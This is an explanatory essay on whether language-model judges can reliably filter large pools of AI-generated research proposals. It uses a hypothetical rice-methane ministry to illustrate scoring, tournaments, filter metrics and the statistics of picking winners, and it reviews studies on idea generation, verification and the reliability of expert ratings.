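# Can language models judge ideas in unfamiliar fields well enough to filter mass-generated proposals?

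## What does it mean to filter ideas with a language model?

A language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of writing, to continue whatever text it receives. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Anyone can use one to cheaply generate thousands of proposals for slowing climate change or treating a disease, but most of them will be poor. Filtering ideas with a language model means having it also read the proposals and pick out the few that deserve somebody's time and money.

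The generator is the model that produces candidate ideas, and the judge is the model that scores, compares or rejects them. One model can do both jobs under different instructions. A judge serves as a filter when people use it to cut a large pool of ideas to a shortlist before anyone tests them. Filtering is hard because the judge has only a description of an untested idea, whereas a reviewer of a finished paper can look at the results. Most research on such filters deals with scientific ideas, much of it with ideas in machine learning, so the findings may not hold for policy proposals or business plans.

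### Why the question is pressing

Conferences and funders already receive more than their experts can comfortably read. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 papers for the main track of its 2026 conference and sent roughly 23,000 to review, nearly twice the previous year's number (AAAI, 2026). Submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning meeting, rose from 11,603 in 2025 to 19,525 in 2026 (ICLR, 2026). Hiemstra (2026) put the 2027 figure at 60,000 in a social-media post.

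Grant applications have grown as well. The European Research Council's Starting Grants, for early-career researchers, drew 7,710 applications in October 2026, up 60.4% in a year, with enough money to fund about one in twenty, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026). AI can explain only part of that rise, because the council had also extended eligibility from seven years after the doctorate to ten, according to Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026). Growth has also been uneven. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions*, estimated that AI helped write 25–50% of economics working papers by the summer of 2026, but found less dramatic growth in submissions to conferences and journals.

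One response is to limit submissions. ICLR now allows each author at most 20 papers, and newcomers to the field only one. Another response is to filter submissions. CRANE, a publicly funded British research network, used an AI tool to reject half the proposals in a cybersecurity call before any person had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). Academics protested, and the network agreed to reassess every application, as Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported.

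### From a thousand ideas to ten

In a hypothetical case, an agriculture ministry wants to reduce emissions of methane, a greenhouse gas, from flooded rice fields, where microbes in the airless mud make it. The ministry can afford ten field trials and uses a generator to produce 1,000 proposals.

Many of the thousand proposals will be the same idea in different words, so the ministry removes duplicates next. Using a second company's model may not add much variety. *IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found that models from different providers converge on one shared region of ideas. A common way to find duplicates is to convert each proposal into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, then drop any proposal whose numbers are too close to another's. A lax threshold leaves forty copies of one popular idea, which can then fill the whole shortlist, while a strict one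 may discard a proposal that differs from a hopeless one only in the detail that would have made it work. Human authors have also used near-duplicates to improve their chances, and AAAI's list of punishable offences includes submitting several near-identical papers, reworded by a language model, as "multiple lottery tickets".

Then the judge goes through what remains, the ministry takes the ten proposals that come out best, and agronomists try them in real fields. Trials are the slow and expensive part. *Forecasting Research Success*, in full *Forecasting Research Success Through Learned Comparison of Scientific Ideas*, starts from just this mismatch: models produce research ideas far faster than anyone can run the experiments. (Whether judging is therefore the step that holds everything else back is a further question.)

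The filter's wrong rejections are harder to discover than its wrong approvals. If it lets a bad idea through, the ministry wastes one trial and finds out. If it rejects a good idea, nobody tests it, so the mistake goes unnoticed unless the ministry sets aside a few trials for rejected proposals.

### Scores, choices and tournaments

Suppose three of the proposals read as follows.

- *Drainage:* let the fields dry out for a week in mid-season, so that air reaches the mud and the microbes stop making methane.
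- *Bacterium:* add to the water an engineered bacterium that consumes methane before it escapes.
- *Loudspeaker:* bury loudspeakers in the mud and shake the methane bubbles loose before they build up.

The simplest judge reads one proposal at a time and gives it a score, say from 1 to 10. It might give drainage 7, bacterium 7 and loudspeaker 5. This takes one reading per idea, and the judge can reject the whole pool if nothing reaches 6. But with 1,000 ideas and ten possible scores, at least 100 ideas must tie on the same score. If that score is near the top, the ministry still can't choose its ten.

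Alternatively, the judge reads two proposals together and picks the better one. Given drainage and bacterium, it has to break the tie, and it picks bacterium. This shows only that the judge prefers bacterium to drainage, which may be a weak proposal, and not where loudspeaker ranks.

A tournament combines many such choices into a ranking. If bacterium beats both of its rivals and drainage beats loudspeaker, the order is clear. But a judge can also prefer bacterium to drainage, drainage to loudspeaker, and loudspeaker to bacterium, which leaves each with one win. In a knockout tournament with those preferences, whichever proposal sits out the first match wins, so the draw decides the result.

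Tournaments also cost more. Comparing every pair among 1,000 ideas takes 499,500 choices. A knockout takes only 999, but it finds a single winner and may send the second-best idea home in the opening round. A compromise borrowed from chess matches ideas with similar records over, say, ten rounds, for 5,000 choices in all. One can then estimate a strength *s* for each idea, such that idea A beats idea B with probability

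*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

An idea of strength 3 should beat one of strength 1 three times in four. Even with correct arithmetic, a tournament of bad ideas still produces a winner. To learn whether the winner is worth a trial, the ministry would have to enter some proposals whose quality it already knows.

How a question is asked matters when researchers compare a model's judgments with people's. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) examines how several studies used a well-known set of human ratings of news summaries. The human raters had seen five summaries side by side and scored them from 1 to 5. The later studies had models score summaries one at a time or in pairs, on scales from 1–3 to 1–100, and measured how well the models' scores agreed with the human ones.

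### What "good" bundles together

"Better" still needs a definition, and the three proposals were chosen to show why. Drainage works and is cheap, but it lacks novelty because farmers in several countries already do it. Loudspeaker is new, and a technician could install it next week, but it isn't sound: methane that escapes early still ends up in the air, and the microbes go on making more. A sound proposal has an argument that is consistent and a method that could achieve the aim. Bacterium is sound, but it might not survive in a real field, which is a doubt about its likely truth (whether the idea will prove right when somebody tests it). It is also uncertain whether anyone could produce enough of it and get permission to release it, which is a doubt about feasibility (whether somebody can carry out the idea with the money, tools and time available). A sound proposal can easily turn out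 false, which is why people run trials. Importance is how much would change if the idea succeeded.

A filter that judged only novelty, even perfectly, would reject the drainage proposal, the only one of the three that certainly works, and keep the loudspeaker. A perfect filter for feasibility alone would also keep the loudspeaker, but it would reject the bacterium, which may be the only proposal worth a new trial. So evidence that a model judges one quality well is not evidence that it can produce a useful shortlist by judging another.

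People who select research make similar distinctions. The post *novel idea generation in llms judgment as bottleneck* sorts bad ideas into those that are not new, not feasible or not significant enough. ICLR says its reviewers judge correctness and significance separately, and calls correctness mostly objective and significance "entirely subjective". Trattner and LaRosa (2026) argue in *AI exposes what grant review really measures* that feasibility and importance can conflict. In their example, one researcher wants to study how AI news systems serve a language with few speakers, for which no dataset exists, and another wants to study a popular English-language system with data that is already available. A panel can reasonably call the English project more feasible, but if panels keep deciding that way, the small language stays unstudied because nobody had studied it before.

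Researchers who test judges often isolate one quality to keep the task manageable. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, built a benchmark (a standard set of test cases) for novelty alone. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* narrows the task further to the novelty of research questions, because judging a whole idea also means judging its method, feasibility and promise in experiments.

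If a language model is asked to score an idea on five criteria, all five scores may reflect one general impression, because models do not reliably keep criteria separate. Chehbouni and colleagues point to studies in which models applied their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the definition they were given, and confused qualities as different as fluency and relevance. Using five filters in a row can instead discard many good ideas. If each filter keeps 80% of the ideas that deserve to survive, and the filters' mistakes are independent, only about a third of those ideas pass all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

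### Measuring a filter

Researchers measure a judge by comparing its verdicts with reference verdicts, called labels. A label may be an expert's rating, a citation count or the result of an experiment, and every measure below is only as trustworthy as the labels it uses.

Pairwise accuracy is how often the judge correctly picks which of two ideas the label marks as better. Random guessing scores 50%, or 25% if the judge sees each pair in both orders and must be right both times. *Forecasting Research Success Through Learned Comparison of Scientific Ideas* reports that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, scored 61.1% at predicting which of two machine-learning ideas would do better on a benchmark. Small models trained specifically on such pairs reached 77.1%.

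Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores or rankings move together, from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). If experts rank the rice proposals bacterium, drainage, loudspeaker, and the judge ranks them drainage, bacterium, loudspeaker, the judge orders two of the three pairs correctly, a pairwise accuracy of 67%. Spearman's correlation, the usual measure for rankings, is 0.5.

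Neither number tells the ministry what will be on its shortlist. For that it needs counts. Suppose 20 of its 1,000 ideas are good and a filter sorts them like this:

| | Filter keeps | Filter rejects | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Good ideas | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Bad ideas | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of good ideas in the pool before filtering, is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Recall, the share of good ideas that the filter keeps, is 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate, the share of bad ideas that it keeps, is 98 of 980, or 10%. Even with these rates, 98 of the 114 ideas it keeps are bad. Filtering still helps, because a randomly chosen idea from those kept has a 14% chance of being good, up from 2%. The ministry can run only ten trials, so it would also need the judge to rank the 114 ideas.

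Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor measure of a filter. This filter gets 898 of 1,000 verdicts right, but one that rejected every idea would get 980 right without finding any good ones. Pairwise accuracy can also mislead. Of the 499,500 pairs in this pool, 96% consist of two bad ideas, so a judge could do very well on a random sample of pairs by telling very bad ideas from weak ones, even if it couldn't recognise a good idea.

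### Four senses of "unfamiliar"

A ministry that had used a language model to judge rice proposals for ten years would have a record of which judgments were right and which were wrong. An unfamiliar field is a harder case, and people use "unfamiliar" to describe at least four different situations.

A field may be unfamiliar because nobody has trained the judge to assess ideas in it, or checked how well it does so. Rice farming would be such a field for a judge trained on machine-learning papers. Its training data may include a great deal of agronomy, but there is no evidence that its verdicts on agronomic proposals are useful.

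Work can also be unfamiliar to a model because it is recent. A model's training text stops at some date, so a model judging ideas using only that text may classify an idea as new when someone published it a month later. Access to a search engine prevents many of these errors.

Search does not help when little has been written about a subject. The small language in Trattner and LaRosa's example has few studies, no dataset, and no agreed measure of success. A model judging ideas about it has to reason from similar cases, and may mistake the lack of literature for a sign that an idea is novel or unpromising.

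Last, an idea may have no precedent in any field. Such an idea can arise even in a subject with a vast literature, so a judge's excellent record on ordinary proposals there offers little reassurance that it will judge the new idea well. This kind of unfamiliarity is also the hardest to study, because it is hard to collect a few hundred unprecedented ideas with known outcomes and see how many the judge would have kept.

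## Is judging ideas or generating them the bottleneck?

The LessWrong post on judgment as a bottleneck offers a guess: a few of every thousand ideas that a language model writes are probably good, but people can't get those few because no model can reliably pick them out. (LessWrong is an online forum for essays, many of them about AI.) Researchers have since adopted much the same premise. *IdeaReward* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that once AI systems generate research ideas at scale, the bottleneck shifts from producing ideas to evaluating them.

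The post's author had built a small program to test this, called the Oscillating Creativity Machine. It wrote three possible solutions to a problem such as climate change, picked the most interesting one, wrote three variations on it, and picked again, for ten rounds. The author hoped that picking well in every round would lead to good ideas even from poor starting ones, as it seems to when people think in the shower. The machine never picked an idea the author thought was great, but the author concedes that it hadn't generated great ideas either, so poor generation may also have been to blame.

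Poor judging or poor idea generation would have produced the same disappointing final idea. Telling them apart requires measuring how much the final choice improves with a better judge and the same ideas, and how much it improves with more or better ideas and the same judge.

### What a better judge is worth

Suppose the quality of the ministry's rice proposals and the judge's scores each follow a bell curve, and are jointly normal with correlation *r*. Roughly, this means the judge is equally good at telling ideas apart at every level of quality. If we measure both in standard deviations from their averages (about two-thirds of proposals lie within one standard deviation), a proposal with score *s* has an expected quality of *r* × *s*. If *r* is 0.35, a proposal that scores 2 standard deviations above average is, on average, only 0.7 standard deviations above average in quality.

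The ministry takes the proposal with the highest score. In a pool of *n* independent proposals, that score is on average *m*(*n*), the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. Gwern, in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, compares several ways to compute it. The winner's expected quality is therefore

*r* × *m*(*n*)

standard deviations above the average of the pool. The table gives this for two correlations that researchers have reported for language-model judges.

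| Ideas in the pool | Best idea in the pool, *m*(*n*) | Winner if *r* = 0.35 | Winner if *r* = 0.59 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.88 | 1.48 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.13 | 1.91 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.35 | 2.27 |

If the alternative is generating more of the same ideas, judging is the bottleneck by a wide margin. With 1,000 ideas, raising *r* from 0.35 to 0.59 improves the chosen idea by about 0.78 standard deviations, while keeping the weaker judge and generating ten times as many ideas improves it by about 0.21. On average, the better judge picks a better idea from 100 than the weaker judge does from 10,000. To match the better judge's choice from 1,000 ideas, the weaker judge would need about 25 million, by the formula for *m*(*n*) in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*.

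Many studies report pairwise accuracy and not a correlation. For two ideas drawn at random from the pool, the difference in quality and the difference in score are again jointly normal with correlation *r*, and they have the same sign with probability

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

A correlation of 0.35 thus corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of 61%, and 0.59 to 70%. Here, that increase of nine percentage points has the same effect as multiplying the pool by 25,000. The conversion from correlation to accuracy holds only for random pairs. Many benchmarks pair a clearly strong idea with a clearly weak one, which raises a judge's accuracy without making it a better judge.

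More ideas are also the crudest improvement one can make to a generator. If its ideas have average quality μ and standard deviation σ, the winner's expected quality is

μ + *r* × σ × *m*(*n*).

A generator whose average idea is 0.78σ better gains the ministry as much as the better judge did, and this gain doesn't require a judge. Greater variety (a larger σ) does require one, because the gain from filtering depends on σ multiplied by *r*. That gain is zero if the judge is guessing or if all the ideas are equally good.

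The same reasoning shows why the Oscillating Creativity Machine's failure is hard to interpret. The best-scored of three variations is on average *r* × 0.85 standard deviations better than a typical variation, or 0.30 if *r* is 0.35. Over ten rounds that adds up to about 3 standard deviations, a good result for a weak judge, but only if a typical variation is as good as the idea it varies. If it is 0.30 standard deviations worse, which is plausible for random changes, the gain disappears.

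Field trials make the judge's job easier, because with ten trials the ministry needs only one good proposal among the ten. If it tests the ten top-scored proposals out of 1,000, and the trials reveal their true quality, the best will be about 2.4 standard deviations above average with the weaker judge and about 2.8 with the better one. Ten proposals chosen at random would give 1.5. The weaker judge followed by ten trials therefore yields a better proposal than the ministry would get by adopting the better judge's first choice (1.9).

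### Why the winner disappoints

The winning proposal out of 1,000 has a score 3.24 standard deviations above average, but with *r* at 0.35 its expected quality is only 1.13 above. A score is partly quality and partly error, and the highest of a thousand scores usually belongs to a fairly good idea that the judge also greatly overrated. A bigger pool gives the ministry a better winner, but it also widens the gap between the winner's score and its quality, (1 − *r*) × *m*(*n*), from 1.0 for ten ideas to 2.5 for ten thousand.

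The *n* in the formula counts independent ideas, and generators repeat themselves. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of that year, write 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics in language-model research. Only about 200 per topic were distinct. New ideas became rarer with each batch until the total levelled off, so a longer run would have added little. Going from 4,000 independent ideas to 200 lowers *m*(*n*) from 3.62 to 2.74, which costs 0.31 standard deviations with the weaker judge and 0.52 with the better one. (The true cost is probably smaller, since two ideas similar enough to count as duplicates can still differ in quality.)

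Quality also need not follow a bell curve. In some fields, a handful of ideas may be worth more than all the others together, a pattern called a heavy tail. If quality has a heavy tail and the judge's errors do not, large pools help more than the table suggests, because an extraordinary idea stands out above any plausible error. If instead the errors have a heavy tail, because the judge occasionally gives nonsense a very high score, a large enough pool does harm. The top-scoring idea will then almost certainly be nonsense or, at best, ordinary.

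Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves a related result for answers that are either right or wrong. As the pool grows, the accuracy of the top-scored answer approaches the accuracy at the top of the scoring scale, however good the scores are lower down. This makes a scoring system hard to trust in unfamiliar fields. One system that combined many checkers chose a correct answer 86–93% of the time on competition mathematics, compared with about 81% when relying on language-model judges. On graduate-level science questions, the same system was right about 43% of the time, less often than a single call to a judge (46–49%).

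The formula also assumes that a judge is equally good at every level of quality. A judge might be able to tell perfectly whether a proposal is above or below average, but nothing more. Its verdicts would correlate with quality at 0.80, and its pairwise accuracy would be 75% if it guessed whenever both proposals fell on the same side. By the formula, its winner out of 1,000 should be 2.6 standard deviations above average. But it could only pick at random from the better half, so its winner would average 0.80 standard deviations above the mean, whether the pool held 1,000 proposals or ten million.

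Real judges seem to lean this way. Xin and colleagues had a range of judges score sets of four machine-learning ideas, taken from conference submissions that reviewers had strongly rejected, rejected, accepted or singled out for praise. Most types of judge clearly separated the strongly rejected ideas from the merely rejected ones, but had trouble telling the better ideas apart. Such a judge is useful for removing the worst proposals, but much less so for choosing ten of the hundred that remain.

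### Five good ideas in a thousand

Some filters return only a yes or a no. Suppose 5 of the ministry's 1,000 proposals are good, and it can choose between two such filters. The lenient one keeps 91.8% of the good proposals and 74.0% of the bad ones, while the strict one keeps 36.2% of the good and 19.9% of the bad. These rates are illustrative. They come from SoundnessBench, a test of whether models recognise unsound research proposals, and nobody has measured them on proposals about rice.

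| | Good ideas kept | Bad ideas kept | Total kept | Share good |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No filter | 5 | 995 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Lenient filter | 4.6 | 736 | 741 | 0.6% |
| Strict filter | 1.8 | 198 | 200 | 0.9% |

If the ministry now tries ten of its remaining proposals at random, its chance of including at least one good idea is 5% without a filter, 6% with the lenient filter and 9% with the strict one. The strict filter raises the chance by four points but discards three of the five good ideas.

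Filtering multiplies the odds that an idea is good by the filter's recall divided by its false-positive rate. This ratio is 1.24 for the lenient filter and 1.82 for the strict one. If 5 in 1,000 ideas are good to begin with, the ratio would have to be 199 for half of the kept ideas to be good. A filter could reach that by keeping 80% of good ideas and only 0.4% of bad ones. Nine independent strict filters in a row would also reach it, but would keep only about one good idea in 9,000.

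Generating more proposals doesn't change the share of good ones among those the filter keeps. Out of 10,000, the strict filter would keep about 2,000, and 0.9% would still be good. A judge that gives finely graded scores does better, because the ministry can consider only the top-scored proposals. If the good ideas are the five best in the pool, and scores and quality are jointly normal, the ten top-scored proposals include on average 0.4 good ones when *r* is 0.35 and about one when *r* is 0.59. A ministry with ten trials would probably find nothing at the lower correlation, but would have a fair chance of finding a good idea at the higher one.

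### Repeated sampling with imperfect checkers

Researchers have studied the same trade-off in mathematics and programming, where a model tries a problem many times and a checker chooses which attempt to submit. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports on a set of mathematics problems, with 10,000 attempts at each. For many problems, the correct answer was rare among the attempts, so a majority vote could pick a wrong answer.

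Iyengar reports that with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, at least one attempt was correct on 98% of the competition problems, while the majority vote was correct on about 43%. A correct answer was nearly always among the attempts, so the bottleneck here was selecting it.

Iyengar also derives a formula for how far extra attempts can help. Let *s* be the probability that the checker accepts an attempt, and *a* the probability that it accepts the attempt and the attempt is correct. If the system makes *N* attempts and submits one of the accepted ones at random, it succeeds with probability

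(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ).

As *N* grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the upper limit is *a*/*s*, the share of accepted attempts that are correct. For the ministry's strict filter, that limit is 0.9%, and ten proposals are enough to reach nine-tenths of it.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found such ceilings in programming. They used a short set of automatic tests as the checker and a much longer set to determine which programs were correct. When they penalized submitting wrong programs that passed the short tests, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. Problems that take many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that passes the short tests on a hard problem is more likely to be wrong. If a wrong program does more harm than a right one does good, the best number of attempts with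 a weak generator can be zero.

Better selection could not always make up for a weak generator. Stroebl and colleagues found that, in many cases, a weak model's programs that passed the tests were correct less often than a strong model's first attempts. *Variation in Verification* (2025), however, found that weaker generators could come close to stronger ones with the same checker. It also found that a larger checker sometimes did not help, for instance on answers from strong generators.

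One reason may be that strong generators make mistakes that are harder to spot. Across 17 models, Iyengar found that the better the model, the more often its wrong programs passed the tests, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early, weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. A better generator makes fewer errors, but a filter that caught the old generator's errors may miss the new one's. If the same is true of ideas, the ministry should retest its filter whenever it changes the generator.

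Asking more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to a set of competition problems were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. On those problems, taking the majority of nine calls instead of one changed the success rate by at most 0.3 percentage points. On the science questions, where judges' mistakes overlapped less, it raised the rate by as much as 4.8 points.

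All these experiments concern problems with a right answer. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI research tools, says that of the stages of creating research, idea generation has the most tools and is the least verifiable, because an idea's value depends on experiments nobody has run. The ceiling for filtering ideas is therefore likely to be lower and much harder to measure.

### Is checking easier than producing?

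People who are optimistic about filters often appeal to the general principle that checking a solution is easier than producing one. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the examples of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but moments to check, and Instagram, which took a team of engineers years to write, but anybody can quickly see whether the site works. Jan Leike, an AI alignment researcher, uses the example of software bugs in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. Finding a bug in a large program is hard, but if another model points one out, deciding whether it is a bug is much easier.

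John Wentworth, who also works on alignment, rejects the principle as a general claim. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) attributes a strong form of it to a colleague, Paul Christiano, and argues against it using household goods as examples. According to Wentworth, people who research any object in their house in depth, such as the keyboard, the carpet or the refrigerator, will usually find that it is bad in ways they never noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have no reason to improve it because buyers don't know what to look for.

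A comment under Wentworth's post gives an example closer to research, a paper reporting that the protein FoxO mediates inflammation during a type of skull surgery. A reader can look for invented data or suspicious statistics, but cannot reliably tell from the paper alone whether the result is right.

Other commenters defended Christiano's side, arguing that a buyer has far less time than someone who investigates refrigerators for a month, and needs only to end up better off, not to find every flaw. One added that a closer look at popular products mostly reveals clever features that a buyer would never have thought of. But another pointed out that people can stick to what they understand when they make something, while anyone checking it must deal with whatever arrives. The same is true of a filter for mass-generated ideas, which has to handle every proposal it is given.

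The halting problem in computer science is an extreme case of judging being harder than generating. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide for every program whether it stops. The usual reply is that a customer who ordered a program that stops can reject any program that doesn't obviously do so. A filter can likewise reject any idea that is hard to assess, but ideas without precedent will then be the first it rejects.

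Experiments have not settled whether language models are better at checking answers than at producing them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites one study that found no advantage for checking on a set of factual questions, and another that documents tasks on which models are better at producing. It does not treat either result as evidence that checking has no advantage in general.

The sudoku is a poor comparison for untested ideas, though. Checking the bacterium proposal would mean putting the bacterium into a rice field and measuring the methane, whereas a judge only predicts how that trial would turn out. There is no general reason why predicting a trial's result should be easier than thinking of the trial.

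Leike's example carries over, but mainly to rejecting proposals. If a second model generates the objection that methane shaken loose by a loudspeaker still ends up in the air, the judge can confirm it without having thought of it. When there is no objection, the proposal may be sound or may have a flaw that no one looked for.

### What limits research ideas

Experiments with research ideas suggest that both judging and generating are bottlenecks. A better judge can choose better ideas from the same pool, but the pools contain less of value than researchers' own work does.

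Si and colleagues changed the judge while keeping the generator the same, though they used models that newer ones have long surpassed. A Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge ranked the distinct ideas in a five-round tournament. In an earlier test on conference submissions rewritten as proposals, it had picked the accepted one of two 71.4% of the time. The paper's first author made a separate selection from the same ideas. Each selection had 49 ideas, and only 17 appeared in both. Experts scored both sets, along with 49 ideas by human researchers, without knowing each idea's source.

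On a scale from 1 to 10, the human ideas averaged 4.68 overall, the model's selection 4.85 and the person's selection 5.34. Having a person instead of the model select from the same pool raised the average by about half a point, roughly three times the gap between the model's selection and the human ideas. However, one person's choices are weak evidence, and the researchers tested each selection against the human ideas but did not test the two selections against each other.

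The reviewers' scores were also inconsistent. When Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two groups, the groups agreed on which ideas ranked at the top and which at the bottom only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model judge agreed with the reviewers 53.3% of the time. The ideas a person chose after searching the whole pool averaged 5.34 out of 10, which does not suggest that the pool held many good ideas that had been overlooked.

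Xin and colleagues compared judges on the same pools with newer models. A generator wrote seven ideas on each of 60 topics, each judge chose one of the seven, and two experts compared the choices. The researchers' own judge was a reward model, which is trained on preferences to score ideas. Leaving out ties, the experts preferred its choice to that of a general-purpose reward model 81.6% of the time, and to that of GPT-5.5, a much larger model, 63.3% of the time, though the result against GPT-5.5 was not statistically significant. Choosing from only seven ideas also limits how much a good judge can gain, since the best of seven is only 1.35 standard deviations above average, compared with 3.24 for the best of a thousand.

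Later work on the 2024 ideas casts doubt on both the generator and the judges. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes how researchers carried out both the AI and the human ideas. Beforehand, reviewers had rated the AI ideas as more likely to be effective than the human ones, 6.00 to 4.83. After the experiments, the AI ideas scored lower, 4.13 to 4.78, although this difference was not significant when each idea counted once. Expert judges who read the descriptions had not predicted the drop. It probably came from the ideas themselves, because the people who ran the experiments had changed only details.

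The best recent evidence that generation is a limit comes from Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*. They had six models write more than 90,000 proposals based on the literature of four areas of AI and computing up to the end of 2025, then compared the proposals with 2026 papers in the same areas. For each paper, they found the most similar proposals and checked whether any shared its problem, motivation, approach or research plan. The proposals scored only 18% of what the 2026 papers scored when compared with one another. Poor selection cannot explain this low result, because no judge had to choose the right proposal.

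The proposals came closer to the papers on what to study than on how to study it. One of the 2026 papers concerned large models that consist of many component networks and use only a few at a time. Such models lose time fetching components that are not in fast memory. The paper's method was to retrain the part that chooses components to favour recently used ones. One proposal by the model Qwen3.8-27B left the network unchanged and tried to predict which components to fetch early. Another proposal by the same model suggested the retraining. In this case the generator had produced the idea that people went on to pursue, and a judge would have had to choose it over a plausible rival.

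Such matches were rare. When Zhong and colleagues enlarged the sets of proposals by up to 17 times, coverage rose slowly and levelled off far below the human level. Eleven reviewers also scored 96 proposals and 96 papers without knowing their source. On a 100-point scale, the proposals trailed the papers by 4 points in presentation and 20 in expected success. Proposals that resembled no human paper trailed by 26 points in expected success, so on average they were not good ideas that researchers had overlooked.

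Zhong and colleagues, though, compared ordinary proposals, not tournament winners, with papers that people had thought worth finishing. A filter is meant to find the best proposals, and averages are weak evidence of how good those are. Several of the generators were also small, cheap models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which got the highest overall rating of the six generators, scored above the papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, but 9 points below them on expected success.

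*Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) tests stronger generators on a narrower task, reaching one particular future idea, and estimates how likely they are to succeed. Waiting for the idea to appear could take impractically long, so the paper uses a version of Twenty Questions. The generator asks questions about a paper it has not seen and assigns a probability to each possible answer. A second model, which knows the paper, picks the answer. An answer to which the generator gave probability *p* counts as −log₂ *p* bits of help, so an answer given a 30% chance counts as 1.74 bits. If the generator reaches the idea after *K* bits of help, its probability of reaching it without help is at least 2⁻ᴷ.

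The best generator, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, needed a median of 69.9 bits on 87 recent deep-learning papers, which guarantees only about one success in 10²¹ attempts. Choosing at random among three leading models lowered the median to 55.8 bits, or about one success in 6 × 10¹⁶. These are lower bounds, so the real chances may be far higher. Wen and colleagues also warn against treating the figure as a threshold that models must pass before they can generate good ideas. A model can write an excellent page even though producing any particular page takes thousands of bits, and there may likewise be a vast number of good ideas that are each improbable. This offers some reassurance to a ministry that would accept any good idea about rice, but a ministry waiting for a particular breakthrough has no assurance that the generated proposals will ever include it.

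## What can a verdict on an untested idea be checked against?

Nobody can look up the true quality of an idea, so every label that researchers test a judge against is a substitute for it.

| Label | What it measures | What it costs | How it can mislead | Does it exist where little has been written? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion of the untested idea | How promising the idea looks | About half an hour per opinion | Experts disagree, and appealing ideas can fail | Yes, if the field has experts |
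| Review scores of a finished paper | How good reviewers find the completed work | Little, if the reviews are public | Scores also reward good experiments and writing | Rarely |
| Citations | How much other researchers refer to the work | Little money, but a wait of a year or more | Fame and fashion attract citations too | Barely, since few papers exist to do the citing |
| Later publication of the same idea | Whether researchers went on to pursue it | Little money, but a wait of months or years | Vague ideas match easily, and ideas ahead of their time score zero | Barely |
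| Result of carrying the idea out | Whether one attempt worked | From some computing time to a season of field trials | A poor attempt can sink a good idea | Yes, if somebody pays for the attempt |

If a field is unfamiliar only because nobody has tested the judge there, as with rice farming, most of these labels already exist and somebody just has to collect them.

### How steady is expert opinion?

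Experts can judge an idea the day it is generated, but their reviews take time. In the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, a review took 32 minutes on average, so three reviews for each of the ministry's 1,000 proposals would take about 1,600 hours. Such scores mostly measure appeal. The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but barely with those for feasibility (0.10). A judge trained on the overall scores would learn very little about whether anyone could carry out the idea.

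Experts agree less about untested ideas than about finished papers. Si and colleagues report 56.1% agreement among their own reviewers, who judged untested ideas, compared with 66.0% for papers at one machine-learning conference and 71.9% at another. The conference reviewers could see experimental results, which probably explains most of the difference.

Experts also disagree with themselves. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers from six departments at Duke University rate seven ideas in each of two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. AI wrote six of the ideas. The seventh, a control, came from a published paper close to the researcher's own field. It was the same in both rounds, but participants didn't know it would return. They rated each idea on nine scales, for a total of 7,938 ratings.

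The test-retest reliability of the control's overall score was 0.586, where 1 would mean that every researcher gave the same score twice. Other ways of treating outliers gave figures up to 0.74. On the study's scale from 0 to 10, a researcher's score would have to move by about 4.4 points before we could be confident that they had changed their mind. Ratings of originality were fairly steady, with an agreement of 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance, but ratings of clarity reached only 0.28.

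The control's average score rose by 0.44 points between rounds (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01). Despite the paper's title, the evidence for this upward drift is weaker than the evidence for noise. The rise was statistically significant only under some treatments of outliers. When a separate group of 24 people rated all seven ideas twice, the average rose by 0.13, which was not significant. Zhang and colleagues also found no significant change in how much weight the researchers gave to originality, clarity and the other criteria.

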